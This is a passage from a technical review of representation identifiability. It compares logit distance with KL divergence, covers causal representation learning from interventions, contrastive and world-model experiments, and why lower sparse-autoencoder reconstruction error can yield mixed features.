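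Similar losses don't imply similar activations. But the two runs also predicted substantially different probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and a loss of 1.19 isn't close to optimal (giving all ten classes equal probability would result in a loss of 2.30). Arranging ten clusters in a plane also requires a partly arbitrary order, which is less necessary in a network with hundreds of activations.

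Their synthetic experiment is more encouraging. They drew points in the plane from a normal distribution and labelled them by direction, with each label covering two opposite slices. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks had more similar activations, and their probabilities were closer under a new distance measure. Greater width could therefore provide some of the similarity that the theorem can't guarantee, though all these networks had two-dimensional activations at the last layer.

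### Distances that do control the activations

The new distance compares log probabilities without weighting them by how likely the labels are. For each label, take its log probability in each network and divide by how much that network's log odds for the label, against a reference label, vary across inputs. Subtract one network's result from the other's. The log-likelihood variance distance is mainly the standard deviation of this difference across inputs, for whichever label makes it largest. (It also includes a version with inputs and labels exchanged, and small terms that make it a proper metric.)

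If this distance is ε and each network has M activations, a measure of dissimilarity between the activations is at most 2Mε. Since the measure can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two activations and about 0.0001 for 4,096. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. Shift each network's logits u(x) so that they average zero over the labels. Then

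d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

With m activations, they prove that

mCCA ≥ 1 − d²/(m·μ),

where μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, among the m directions available to them. For the coins, d² is 8s², μ is 4s² and m is 2, so the bound is 0 at every s. The true value is 0.5. The bound gives no false reassurance as the loss falls, and it shows that the logit distance has to be small compared with the spread of the logits themselves.

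Another of their theorems concerns linear probes. Suppose a linear classifier on the first network's activations gives exactly the right probabilities for some concept. Then some linear classifier on the second network's activations matches those probabilities to within a KL divergence of ½‖A‖²d², where d is the logit distance between the networks and A expresses the first classifier's weights as a combination of output vectors. If the concept lies along a direction that hardly changes any logit, ‖A‖ is large, so the guarantee is weak even when the logit distance is small.

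The logit distance and the KL divergence are related by

2·KL ≤ d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ)·KL,

where τ is the lowest probability that either network ever gives to any label. A small logit distance therefore implies a small KL divergence, but the reverse depends on τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor on the right is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

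Real language models are much further from the favourable case. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that GPT-2-1.5B gave to every token in its vocabulary over 16 sequences. Only 0.0023% of them exceeded 0.01, or roughly one token per position. In the paper's three-label example, the gap between the second and third logits is 8 for (−1, −4, 4) and 15 for (1, −9, 6), yet the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities is only about 0.002.

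### Students that copy the answers and lose the concepts

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising KL divergence. The teacher's logits are known exactly, so researchers can compare the two distances. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students on KL divergence and others on the absolute or squared differences between logits.

One of their tests used generated images of birds from 33 classes. Each image also had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. They trained the teacher to predict both class and attribute from ten activations, but trained the students only on its class outputs. They then used a linear probe to try to predict the attribute from each network. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

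| Measure | Teacher | KL student | Student on absolute logit differences | Student on squared logit differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird class | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe accuracy on attribute | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| mCCA with teacher, birds | – | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| mCCA with teacher, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| mCCA with teacher, synthetic data | – | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

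The KL student classified birds slightly more accurately than its teacher but lost almost all the linear information about attributes. A researcher could not have detected this from the student's accuracy.

However, these experiments don't compare students at the same KL divergence. On the birds and the synthetic data, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. Part of the KL students' failure may therefore come from slow or incomplete training rather than from the distance itself. A cleaner test would match the students on KL divergence before comparing probes.

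Matching logits also has a drawback. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be mostly noise, and a student that copies them uses capacity to fit it. They left experiments on language models to future work, but Kim and colleagues have shown that a related method is practical at that scale. It matches the differences between logits for all pairs of tokens, using computation that grows only in proportion to the vocabulary. With teachers of up to 9 billion parameters, it outperformed recent KL-style methods on instruction following and other tasks. Those results concern the students' answers, so we can't infer from them whether linear concepts survived.

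### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

The cases so far had the right model family but an imperfect fit. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some identifiability results fail completely when the fit is perfect but the assumptions are slightly false.

Results for polynomial or piecewise linear mixing functions are fragile because either class can approximate any continuous invertible function as closely as we like, including those that hide the factors. If the true mixing function is slightly outside the class, some function inside the class fits the data almost perfectly but gives the wrong factors.

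Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrated this with two Gaussian factors and a piecewise linear approximation to a twist like the one in the earlier sections. In theory, the piecewise linear function is identifiable up to a linear map. They started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, but training moved it to a plain rotation of the observed data. The signal favouring the true solution was too weak to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

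Near-isometric mixing, which Nelson and colleagues also assume for autoencoders, is more robust. Let Θ measure how far the mixing function is, on average, from preserving small distances. If a researcher picks the most nearly isometric representation that fits the data, and the factors are independent and suitably non-Gaussian, linear ICA recovers them with

MCC ≥ 1 − C·Θ²

when Θ is small enough. For a mixture that is linear apart from a nonlinear part of size η, the shortfall is likewise at most proportional to η². Halving the violation cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. The constant C isn't known for realistic data, though, and finding the most isometric representation is a hard optimisation problem. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the data distribution exactly, so it can't be combined directly with an imperfect loss.

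For some training losses, a nearly optimal value is enough to control the activations. Klindt and colleagues give a bound of this kind for LeJEPA, which is possible because LeJEPA's loss compares activations directly and has no equivalent of a label with negligible weight. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives a similar bound for networks that predict the effects of actions. This second bound weakens as nonlinear functions of the factors become nearly as predictable as the factors themselves.

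A bound of this kind can still be useless in practice. *InfluenceField* (2026) proves that, once the loss is below a threshold, the error in an estimated matrix of causal influences shrinks with the square root of the loss. The threshold is so low that no trained checkpoint reaches it.

### What a falling loss curve leaves open

If we again treat the world as the second softmax model, the logit distance between the network and the true next-token probabilities has to fall relative to the spread of the true logits. A falling cross-entropy shows only that the KL divergence from the truth is falling, which is a weaker condition. We can't compute the logit distance for natural text because nobody knows the true probabilities of unlikely tokens.

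Distances between two trained models are easier to compute, but researchers have mostly measured KL divergence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared copies of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The loss fell throughout training, but the KL divergence between copies rose between steps 256 and 2,000, as they went from mostly reproducing word frequencies to using context. Copies of the larger models then slowly converged again, while copies of the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, copies ended further apart than at initialisation. Since d² is at least twice the KL divergence, the logit distance can't have been small where the KL divergence was large.

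*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also compares copies of Pythia-410M and finds that two runs with spikes in their training loss stand out from the rest. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) is closer to the comparison required by the theory because it compares log probabilities directly. But it uses only the tokens that occur in the text, and the problem in the theorem comes from the tokens that don't. Its distance is designed to approximate KL divergence, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.89 for two Llama 2 models.

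Other work compares the activations of trained models. Nelson and colleagues found that activations from two copies of Pythia-160M matched fairly well after a linear map. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports moderate to high linear similarity between the final layers of most pairs of instruction-tuned models. These results suggest that training keeps real models away from the worst cases, perhaps because of how networks learn early in training. But no published work seems to compare logit distance and linear similarity on the same large language models.

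At each checkpoint of the Pythia copies, a researcher could compute the KL divergence, the logit distance relative to the spread of the logits, and the linear fit between the last layers. If the linear fit followed KL divergence just as closely as it followed logit distance, the theorem's bad cases would probably not matter much for these models.

Agreement between copies still wouldn't show that either had found the true factors. To test whether a model had, researchers could generate text with a planted latent variable, as in Jerpelea's experiment, from a language model whose probabilities they know, and train new models on that text. Throughout training, they could track the loss, the logit distance from the true probabilities and the R² of a linear probe for the variable, then compare checkpoints with nearly the same loss but different logit distances. If the probe did better at the checkpoints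 with smaller logit distances, the loss curve alone would be poor evidence that a model had recovered the variable.

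## Whether the training data contain the changes that identify causes

The impossibility theorems concern data from one fixed distribution, which isn't enough to distinguish the twisted Gaussian code from the true factors. But suppose the same process also runs in a second setting, where the standard deviation of z1 is doubled. The true factors stay independent there, but the two parts of the twisted code become dependent. A method that looks for one encoder giving independent factors in both settings can therefore reject the twisted code.

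Theorists have worked out how much change of this kind is enough. It is harder to say whether ordinary training data contain it.

### Side information

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every observation x comes with a second observed variable u, such as a date, a class label or the name of a source. Its method, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder in which the distribution of the factors depends on u. The factors must be independent once u is known, though they can be dependent overall. For example, temperature and daylight rise and fall together over a year, but within a single month they may be nearly independent.

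The distributions must also change enough with u. To define "enough", we can write the log density of each factor as λᵢ(u)·Tᵢ(zᵢ), plus terms that depend only on zᵢ or only on u. For a normal factor with mean zero and a changing variance, T is z² and λ is −1 divided by twice the variance. Suppose two models, with factors z and z′, both fit the data perfectly.

1. The models give the same log p(x|u) for every x and u.
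2. Subtract the equation for a reference value u0. The mixing function is the same for u and u0, so its effect on the density cancels.
3. Up to a constant, the sum of (λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u0))·Tᵢ(zᵢ) over all factors then equals the same sum for the other model.
4. With n factors, collect this equation for n values of u. If their λ differences are linearly independent, inverting the matrix gives T(z) = A·T′(z′) + c.

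Roeder and colleagues used almost the same algebra for softmax predictors, with the label in place of u. If each factor's density has k changing terms instead of one, the condition requires nk + 1 suitable values of u, including u0. When u changes only the means of normal factors, T(z) is z, so the factors are recoverable up to a linear map. Other changes, such as in variance, often reduce A to a reordering.

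Having many settings doesn't help if the factors always change together. For example, if each setting scales the variances of z1 and z2 equally, the cloud of points is always round, and the twisted code fits every setting perfectly.

Some theorems also require separate parts of the data x to be independent once the factors z are known. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives chest X-rays as a counterexample. How deeply a patient breathes in affects many regions of the image, so the regions remain dependent even when the disease is known. Under further conditions, the paper bounds the resulting error in terms of the size of the violation. But the bound allows any smooth invertible map of the factors, so a small error wouldn't guarantee that a linear probe works.

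### One intervention for each factor

Independence given u is a poor assumption for causal variables, because a cause and its effect usually stay dependent within any one setting. This may partly explain why iVAE did so badly in Yamada and colleagues' comparison, where the factors influenced one another. Interventions can replace the independence assumption.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study factors with linear causal links and a linear mixing function. In their example, z2 is pure noise, e2, and z1 = e1 − z2, where e1 and e2 are independent with variance 1. The observations are x1 = −2z1 + 2z2 and x2 = 2z1 − z2. Substituting for z1 gives

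x1 = −2e1 + 4e2, and x2 = 2e1 − 3e2.

So the data also fit a model in which e1 and e2 are the factors and neither causes the other. An intervention that cuts the variance of z2 to 1/4 doesn't distinguish the two models, because the second still matches the data exactly if the same change is made to e2.

Intervening on z1 does distinguish the two models. Suppose the intervention removes the influence of z2 and gives z1 a new random value with variance 1. Then x1 has variance 8 and covariance −6 with x2. In the rival model, changing e1 can't reduce the variance of x1 below 16. Changing e2 can reduce it to 8, but the covariance is then −7.

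Squires and colleagues prove that this generalises. With d factors, baseline data plus one perfect intervention on each factor are enough for recovery. A perfect intervention removes the influence of the factor's usual causes. The researcher doesn't need to know which factor each intervention changed. With fewer than d interventions, recovery fails in the worst case.

In the example, however, each model's factors are a linear map of the other's, so a linear probe for z1 or z2 would have an R² of 1 whichever model's factors a network had learned. When the mixing is linear, a missing intervention can prevent a researcher from separating the factors or finding which causes which, but it doesn't stop a linear probe from reading them.

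Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow any smooth invertible mixing function but keep linear causal links with Gaussian noise. They compare the density of x after an intervention with its density at baseline. The mixing function's effect again cancels in the ratio of the two densities, and the log of that ratio is a quadratic function of the factors. Apart from shifts in the mean, an intervention on one factor makes this function vary in at most two directions, which is enough to work out the factors step by step. One perfect intervention per factor identifies them up to order and scale. If two of those interventions are missing, even recovery up to a linear transformation can fail.

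The kind of intervention matters too. If every intervention changes only the noise in factors that have causes, any causal graph fits the data. The usual textbook intervention, which holds a factor at one exact value, doesn't guarantee linear recovery either, so the theorem requires interventions that leave the factor random.

Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish each intervention's data from the baseline data, using an output layer with the quadratic form above. On images of five balls whose coordinates influenced one another, it reached a linear R² of 0.91 and an MCC of 0.94, compared with 0.36 and 0.31 for an ordinary VAE. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the interventions and how much from the specially designed output layer. In another test, where the interventions changed variances but not means, the same kind of network had an MCC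 of only 0.05. The factors were identifiable in theory, but training often failed to find the best solution.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption of linear Gaussian causes as well. They use two different perfect interventions on each factor. In the ratio of the two densities, everything cancels except a function of that one factor. Any other model that fits must have a single variable with a matching ratio, so that variable is a function of the factor alone. The researcher must know which datasets form a pair, though not which factor they share. With only two factors, the baseline and one intervention on each are enough, unless the distributions happen to be finely tuned to one another.

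| Result | Causal links | Mixing | Perfect interventions per factor | Recovery up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | 1 | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian noise | Any smooth invertible | 1 | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth invertible | 2 | Order and nonlinear rescaling |

The last result doesn't ensure that a linear probe will predict the factor well. If the factor z is standard normal and the network stores z + z³, the network has isolated z perfectly, but a linear probe for z has an R² of 0.73.

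von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested whether likelihood could pick out the right model. They simulated 50 processes with two factors and fitted models that differed in their assumed causal graph and intervention targets. The correctly specified model usually had the highest likelihood on held-out data, and it was the only one to recover the factors closely. With suitable data, then, a better fit can indicate the true factors after all. But each model treated the three datasets separately and had to explain all of them with one mixing function and a single changed mechanism per intervention. Ordinary training on pooled data has no such constraint.

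### Invariance instead of causality

Some of these results may not depend on causality. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that most of them rely on knowing that something stays the same across datasets. The encoder must retain the information in the unchanged factors, and some part of its output must show the same invariance. If including any other factor in that part would break the invariance, the part captures only the unchanged factors, up to an invertible map. They show that 30 earlier results are special cases.

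To test the argument, they invented a change that makes no causal sense. In a chain where z1 causes z2 and z2 causes z3, they replaced z2 with a new random variable but let z3 keep responding to the old z2. They then trained an autoencoder with a penalty that kept the distribution of two of its outputs the same before and after the change. A nonlinear regression on those two outputs had an R² of 0.86 for z1, 0.87 for z3 and 0.07 for z2. The method isolated the two unchanged factors without a real intervention.

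This makes the conditions easier to meet, because two newspaper reports of the same event, or a text and its translation, might supply a useful invariance without an experiment. But Yao and colleagues also prove that factors not subject to any invariance generally can't be identified. Finding which factors cause which still requires causal assumptions.

Another way to relax the goal is to recover only chosen concepts instead of every latent factor. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines these concepts as linear functions of the latent factors. It uses datasets formed by conditioning instead of intervention, such as texts in which a concept has roughly a certain value. The number of datasets required grows with the number of concepts, not the number of factors. This suits interpretability, where a researcher may care about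 a few variables out of thousands, but someone has to name the concepts and collect data in which they vary.

### Pairs that change too little

Like LeJEPA, contrastive learning trains an encoder to match related views of a scene. Its usual loss, InfoNCE, also penalises similarity to unrelated scenes. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) analyse InfoNCE for factors spread evenly over a sphere, with activations on a sphere of the same dimension. Their diversity condition requires that a related view of any scene can reach every region of factor space that occurs in the data. In their standard setting, where related views can land anywhere but usually land near the original scene, every encoder that minimises the loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

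Real pairs often break the condition because some factors stay fixed. For example, if the second view is a recoloured copy of a photograph, the object's position doesn't change. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that in such cases, an encoder that slightly shrinks the factors that vary, then rescales the whole vector to length 1, has a strictly lower loss than any rotation of the true factors.

For example, suppose u and v each account for half of the squared length, and the two views' v parts are 60° apart. The similarity between the views is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Shrinking v by 20% raises it to 0.80. For a small shrinkage s, this gain is proportional to s, while the penalty for spreading unrelated scenes less evenly is proportional to s², so a small enough shrinkage always gives a net gain.

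Such a slight distortion would hardly affect a linear probe, but trained networks did far worse. The table gives the linear R² for three factors under different mixing functions. One factor is fixed in every results column except the first.

| Mixing function | All factors vary | One fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, encoder designed to invert the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
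| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The fixed factor probably explains the collapse. Its value is almost enough to identify which view belongs to the pair, so an encoder can do well by winding u around the sphere and ignoring v. Yao and colleagues' theorem allows this because it guarantees recovery of an unchanged factor only up to an invertible map.

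The corrected loss compares each pair only with scenes that have the same u. Rotations of the true factors minimise it, but so do other maps, such as one that replaces u with its absolute value, which leaves every similarity in the loss unchanged. A linear probe would then recover both parts of v and nothing of u, for an average R² of 0.67. The networks scored close to that, although they may have found a different solution. The correction also requires knowing which scenes share u. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest using further altered copies of the same image to approximate such scenes, and they present the loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

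The last column shows that a suitable architecture can make up for missing variation, but designing that architecture required knowing the mixing function, as in the LeJEPA experiments.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict almost perfectly without generalising in terms of the variables that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

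They then tested its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn from limited data. They fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that generalised from these Newtonian variables should make similar predictions for states in which the variables have similar values. Instead, the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

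The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19·m1)). When they repeated the search on a comparison model that received the true variables, it found Newton's law every time.

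One objection is that the training data contained very little information about planetary mass. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. The force on a planet does depend on its mass, which the comparison model received directly. The training sequences also included none of the collisions or pushes that would have revealed mass. But the lack of information about mass doesn't explain why three of the five formulas omitted distance, which the transformer could compute from its input.

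Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and compared predictions for different move sequences. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for making similar predictions for sequences that led to the same board and 0.62 for distinguishing sequences that led to different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards, so the networks had kept the information needed to predict the next move.

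Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read the board from OthelloGPT's activations almost perfectly. But activations that represent the board can also represent the order of the moves, and fine-tuning may use either. A high R² from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a network will use the probed variable when it learns something new.

### Agents that have to cope with change

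The case for optimism is that sufficiently varied training supplies interventions without anyone labelling them. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) supports this idea with a proof about agents that make good decisions under a wide range of interventions, including random mixtures of them. An observer can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect such an agent's reward from its choices under all these interventions. If those choices are only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate causal model.

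A simple bet shows how an agent's choices can reveal the probabilities it acts on. The agent wins a point for correctly guessing whether an event will happen. With probability q, an intervention switches on the event's cause, and otherwise another intervention prevents the event. If the cause produces the event with probability p, the event happens with probability q·p, so a good agent guesses "yes" when q·p is above 0.5. An agent that switches its guess at q = 0.625 must be acting as if p = 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

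Passive observation generally can't determine such probabilities, so an agent that handles all these changes must have obtained causal information from interventions during training or from built-in assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents that pursue many goals that can each take many steps. The agent's choices between goals let an observer estimate how the environment responds to each action, and the estimates improve as the goals take more steps. Agents that are good only at one-step goals need not contain a model of these responses.

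The orbit transformer doesn't contradict either theorem, because it failed the kind of adaptation that they assume. The theorems support weaker conclusions about reading activations than the papers' titles suggest. Both take the relevant variables as given and extract the model from the agent's behaviour, so the agent could store it in a form that no linear probe can read. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine its reward, and that it can adjust to each change. A network known to be robust only to the changes that someone tested may have a much more limited causal model.

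### Testing web text

Web text contains some natural interventions. In many debating contests, organisers assign sides at random, so the position a speaker argues for does not depend on what the speaker believes. Software logs record what happened after a programmer changed one line. A language model trained to run code also makes changes itself and receives the results. But many factors, including a writer's hidden motives, may rarely change independently of everything else, and the text seldom shows which factor has changed.

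Researchers could begin by labelling factors such as topic, stance and formality in text from many sources in the corpus, then estimating how each factor's distribution differs between sources. If the differences comfortably satisfied iVAE's condition, the sources would vary enough, at least for those factors. If one combination of factors hardly changed separately from the others, recovering it would have to depend on something other than these differences. Researchers would also need to check that the factors were independent within each source, and the test would miss any unlabelled factor.

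A controlled experiment could test whether the missing changes matter. Researchers could generate text from several planted factors that influence one another, with occasional events that reset one factor at random. They would train identical models on corpora of the same size, each lacking the resets for a different factor, then measure the linear R² for every factor and repeat Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test. If models did worse mainly on the factor whose resets were missing, the content of the training data would limit what interpretability can find. If they recovered that factor just as well, the architecture and training process would be compensating for the missing resets. Half of the corpora could mention each reset explicitly, which would show whether a model needs explicit statements that an intervention took place.

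## Whether reconstructing activations better finds the model's own features

A model may learn variables that differ from the ones behind its training data, and researchers would still want to find them. The main tool for finding a model's own features without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train SAEs to reconstruct the model's activations, so the problem from the earlier sections also applies to SAEs. An SAE can reconstruct activations very accurately from directions that the model doesn't use.

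SAEs are based on the assumption that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, with only a few features present on any input. At the word "Canada", for example, the sum might include directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions can contain a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

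An SAE tries to undo this sum in two steps.

1. The encoder computes a strength for every unit, a = σ(W(h − b) + c), where h is the list of activations and σ sets most strengths to zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Da + b. Each column of D is the direction that one unit adds, and together the columns form the dictionary.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Designs differ mainly in σ. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit. Older SAEs add an L1 penalty on the total strength.

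Researchers usually compare SAEs at the same L0, the average number of active units, because allowing more active units makes reconstruction easier. They prefer the SAE with the lower error because they have no list of true features to check against, and it seems reasonable that a few wrong directions would reconstruct the activations badly.

### Two features and one active unit

Better reconstruction can fail to find the model's own features. Suppose a model has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Both are present on half of the inputs, and each is present alone on a quarter. An input has 1.5 features on average, but the SAE is allowed to activate only one of its two units per input.

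For simplicity, suppose the biases are zero and each unit's encoder and decoder weights are the same vector d, which has length 1. The unit reconstructs h as (h·d)d, with squared error ‖h‖² − (h·d)². The SAE activates whichever unit has the larger h·d.

The true dictionary has units (1, 0) and (0, 1). It reconstructs h perfectly when only one feature is present. When both are present, h is (1, 1), with squared length 2, and either unit alone captures only 1 of that, leaving a squared error of 1. The mean squared error is therefore ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.50.

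Now tilt each unit by an angle θ towards the other feature, giving (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ).

- For a lone feature, h·d = cos θ, so the error is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ.
- For both features, h·d = cos θ + sin θ, whose square is 1 + sin 2θ, so the error is 1 − sin 2θ.

The mean squared error is

½·sin²θ + ½·(1 − sin 2θ) = ¾ − ¼·cos 2θ − ½·sin 2θ.

Its derivative is zero when tan 2θ = 2, which gives θ = 31.7° and an error of 0.19. Tilting only one unit lowers the error further.

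| Dictionary | Error on a lone feature | Error on both | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both units tilted by 31.7° | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| One unit tilted by 38.0° | 0.38 for one feature, 0 for the other | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Anyone who chose a dictionary by reconstruction error would reject the true one. In the second row, unit 1 consists of 0.85 of feature 1 and 0.53 of feature 2, so raising it to strengthen feature 1 also adds a good deal of feature 2. The model itself does not mix the features, and a linear probe on h would still read both perfectly.

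The problem disappears if the SAE can activate two units whenever both features are present. The true dictionary then has zero error, so no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations better.

### Too few active units

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves two theorems about this effect. In the first, there are two features and the SAE activates one unit per input. The dictionary with the lowest error then mixes the features if they ever occur together. The second theorem covers any number of features at right angles to each other. If some inputs contain more features than the number of units the SAE can activate, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

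Suppose the unit for feature i is tilted by a tiny amount ε towards feature j. On some inputs, this unit is active and feature j is present, but the limit on active units keeps feature j's own unit off. The tilt then recovers part of the missing feature, so the error falls in proportion to ε. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to ε². In the example above, when both units are tilted by 1°, the reduction is 0.017 and the increase is 0.00015. Gradient descent will therefore move away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

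Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs on artificial activations with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE found all the features. With an L0 of 5, every unit mixed features, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary limited to the same L0. With an L0 of 18, some units were mixed but many were still correct. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training didn't fully repair the damage, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 produced the correct features.

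The theorems don't quite explain the pattern of mixing in trained SAEs. In a smaller experiment with five features, units mixed in positive amounts of features that were positively correlated with their own, negative amounts of those that were negatively correlated, and none of those that were uncorrelated. The second theorem predicts positive mixing if two features ever compete for a place. In the worked example, the two features occur together on 50% of inputs, while independent features that common would do so on 56%. They are therefore negatively correlated, yet their units tilt towards each other. The theorem leaves out the biases that the trained SAEs had, which may account for the difference.

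The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a test that doesn't require them. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 units on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B and measured the average cosine between pairs of dictionary directions, ignoring sign. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If many units mix in the same feature, their directions become more alike and the average rises. With artificial features, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, linear probes that predicted labels from a few SAE units also did best near that L0. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

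This fits the theory, but an SAE with few active units also leaves out more of the activations, which could hurt the probes without any mixing. In one layer the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average cosine mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary, because at an L0 of 750 some units seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

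### Good reconstruction at the right L0

Setting L0 correctly is the obvious remedy, and in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs that already had the correct L0. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features were uncorrelated, and on average 20 were present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20. They tested TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

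The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, the R² of the rebuilt activations. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a unit whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true in real models, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

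TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, at least when they were equally common, so the other designs failed because of how they were built or trained. But in the more realistic case, explained variance did not reveal that one SAE had found about five times as many features as the rest. Almost all the features they found were common, which makes sense because a rare feature contributes little to the average error.

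This test was harsh because twenty features active at once in 100 dimensions overlap heavily, whereas a typical SAE on Gemma-2-2B might activate 160 units in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, where reconstruction was a better guide to whether an SAE had found the true features. The table shows the results with 20 active units. The last column averages the best-matching cosine for each feature or unit.

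| SAE | Explained variance | Mean best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Reconstruction and recovery rank the designs in the same order here, but they can rank SAEs with different values of L0 in opposite orders. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 activations. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Inputs contained 1.6 features on average, so all these TopK SAEs had more units available than the average input needed. A feature counted as recovered if some unit had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

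| Active units | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error was the worst at finding features. But when Bal compared two designs that both activated about four units, TopK had a lower error than an SAE with an L1 penalty (0.011 against 0.014) and also recovered more features (100% against 77%). Reconstruction error can therefore be fair for comparing designs at a suitable L0 but very misleading for choosing L0.

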